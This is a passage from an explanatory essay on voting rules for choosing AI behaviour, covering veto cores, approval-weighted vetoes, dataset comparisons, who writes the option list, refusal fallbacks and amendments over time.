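Language models seemed good at writing common-ground statements, but they did worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, a model that knew only the topic scored 27.8 percent, where lower is better, while a random choice scored 17.5 percent. Giving the model descriptions of the voters improved its score to 10.7 percent, but veto by consumption scored 0.13 percent. Chooi and colleagues had expected models to struggle here because developers train them to suit the general population. A developer that asks its own model to write a compromise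 may therefore get one that doesn't suit the people it is meant for.

### Choosing which options to permit

Rules for AI often need to define a range of acceptable behavior rather than a single best statement. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues study this kind of decision in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026). Voters rank the options and say which ones they find acceptable. The result can contain any number of options, or none.

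The simplest rule permits every option that a fixed share of voters, such as half, accepts. It is easy to explain because it applies to each option separately. But it treats scattered objections the same as those of a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom.

The Disapproval Veto Core lets a minority veto options in proportion to its size, but only options that all its members find unacceptable. This stops people from blocking something they find acceptable just to get something they like more. It can also permit options that hardly anyone accepts, if the people who reject them don't agree on enough better ones.

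The Approval-Weighted Veto Core makes unpopular options easier to block. It compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. A group of s voters out of n can then always rule out a share s/(n − s) of the options. Small groups gain little from the change, while groups close to half of the electorate gain a lot:

| Objectors out of 100 | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
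|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of options | 11% of options |
| 30 | 30% | 43% |
| 45 | 45% | 82% |

Every option that passes the approval-weighted rule also has the approval of at least half of the voters.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One contains people's judgments of AI responses to ethical questions, with four responses per question. The others cover political elections, priorities for kidney transplants, dilemmas for self-driving cars and computer-generated votes. The table shows how often two of the rules permitted at least one option that the other principle would exclude:

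| Dataset | 50% threshold permits an option that a minority could veto | Disapproval Veto Core permits an option that fewer than half accept |
|---|---|---|
| AI responses (319 cases) | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections (9) | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney transplants (60) | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving cars (60) | 0 | 60 |

In the computer-generated votes, the 50 percent threshold failed in 115 of 600 cases. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had no failures of either kind, as is mathematically guaranteed. It permitted about as many options as the 50 percent threshold, so the extra protection for minorities did not make it much stricter overall.

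Dong and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, under which a rule must exclude every option that anyone rejects if at least one option is acceptable to everyone. This requirement would have applied in 175 of the 319 AI-response cases. It seems too strict for an AI model with many users, since one person could exclude an answer that everyone else accepts if all users accept some other answer. Tessler and colleagues worry that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements, and this requirement would make that more likely.

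### When no option receives consent

Moulin's guarantee that something survives does not ensure that anyone finds it acceptable. Ten voters and eleven statements can illustrate a case that Dong and colleagues discuss. Each of the first ten statements is acceptable to nine voters, but a different voter ranks each one last. All ten voters find the eleventh statement unacceptable and rank it second to last. Each voter strikes the statement they rank last, so only the eleventh survives.

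The Approval-Weighted Veto Core excludes the eleventh statement because nobody accepts it. But it lets each voter block the statement they rank last, so it permits nothing, even though each of the other ten statements has 90 percent approval. Dong and colleagues suggest that a community willing to give minorities less than proportional protection might reasonably permit all ten.

Their rules only narrow the list and leave the final choice to a later stage. But an AI model has to respond to a question somehow, and a developer may decide that it should refuse whenever no answer has consent. Suppose 45 percent of people accept a detailed answer, 40 percent accept a cautious one and 20 percent accept a refusal. If an answer needs 50 percent acceptance, the model refuses, even though refusal is the least accepted of the three responses. People who want a refusal then only need to withhold approval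 from the other two responses. Opponents of a Community Note can block it in the same way.

A developer could instead put refusal on the list and hold it to the same standard. If refusal fails too, the model needs another fallback. One method that Dong and colleagues use for comparison always selects something, because it picks the options with the least total disapproval. In 18 of the 600 computer-generated cases, and in none of the other datasets, it permitted an option that a minority could have vetoed. For some systems, the fallback could be a person. Dong and colleagues mention automated electricity grids, whose operators decide which actions the system may take without human approval. But a chatbot with millions of users can't refer every disputed question to a person.

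### Who writes the list

A veto over 30 percent of the options is worth little if someone else can fill the list. Suppose seven people want an AI model to share political opinions and three do not. They choose from eleven statements:

| Statements that allow opinions | Statements that forbid them | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | A statement that forbids opinions |
| 8 | 3 | A statement that allows opinions |

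With the first list, the three strike every statement that allows opinions, but with the second they can strike only three of the eight. The voters and the rule are the same, so whoever writes the list decides the result. The Schulze method handles exact duplicates better, because extra copies of a statement don't affect which position wins.

Counting every option equally is itself a choice, and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) describes a general version in which options can have different weights. If the weights match each option's share of first-choice votes, statement 1 of the original eleven has 70 percent of the weight and statement 11 has the other 30 percent. The group of seven can now block everything except statement 1, so the result changes and the majority gets its first choice. An intermediate version weights each option by how many voters rank it among their top few.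 Counting more places gives minorities more protection and reduces the majority's power.

The problem also arises when the options are complete AI policies, meaning rules for what a system does in every situation. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) represents all possible policies as points in a geometric space. Each of n people in turn removes the part of the remaining space they like least, equal to about 1/n of the original volume. Some policies always survive, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest total value. A person's veto therefore depends on how much volume the policies they dislike occupy. The paper's experiments, which simulated monitoring five warehouses, tested other voting rules but not this one.

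Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest generating the statements with a politically moderate language model, or drawing people at random from the population and having a model write a statement from each person's point of view. Random drawing gives the developer less influence, but a large group would then supply most of the statements. The Habermas machine prevents exact repeats but has no special mechanism for making the set of statements representative.

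*Habermolt* (2026) describes a related system in which AI agents represent the participants and can add a statement when they think an important position is missing. This takes some control away from the developer. The system still uses the Schulze method. If it used a proportional veto instead, a group whose agents added many similar statements could use up other people's vetoes, so the system would need to limit submissions or merge near-duplicates.

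### What happens at the next amendment

The proportional veto protects a group only during a single choice from one list. Suppose the group of six and the group of four have settled on statement 5, and someone later proposes replacing it with statement 1. Moulin's formula, applied to these two options, lets the six rule out one and the four rule out none. The proportional veto is then the same as simple majority rule, and the four lose the compromise.

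Requiring seven votes to replace statement 5 would protect the compromise but would also let any four people keep it after circumstances had changed. Another solution is to repeat the whole procedure on a fixed date with a new list that includes the current statement. The four would then regain their full veto, and the current statement would have no advantage. Someone would still have to set the date and approve the list, and for a company's AI model that would normally be the company.
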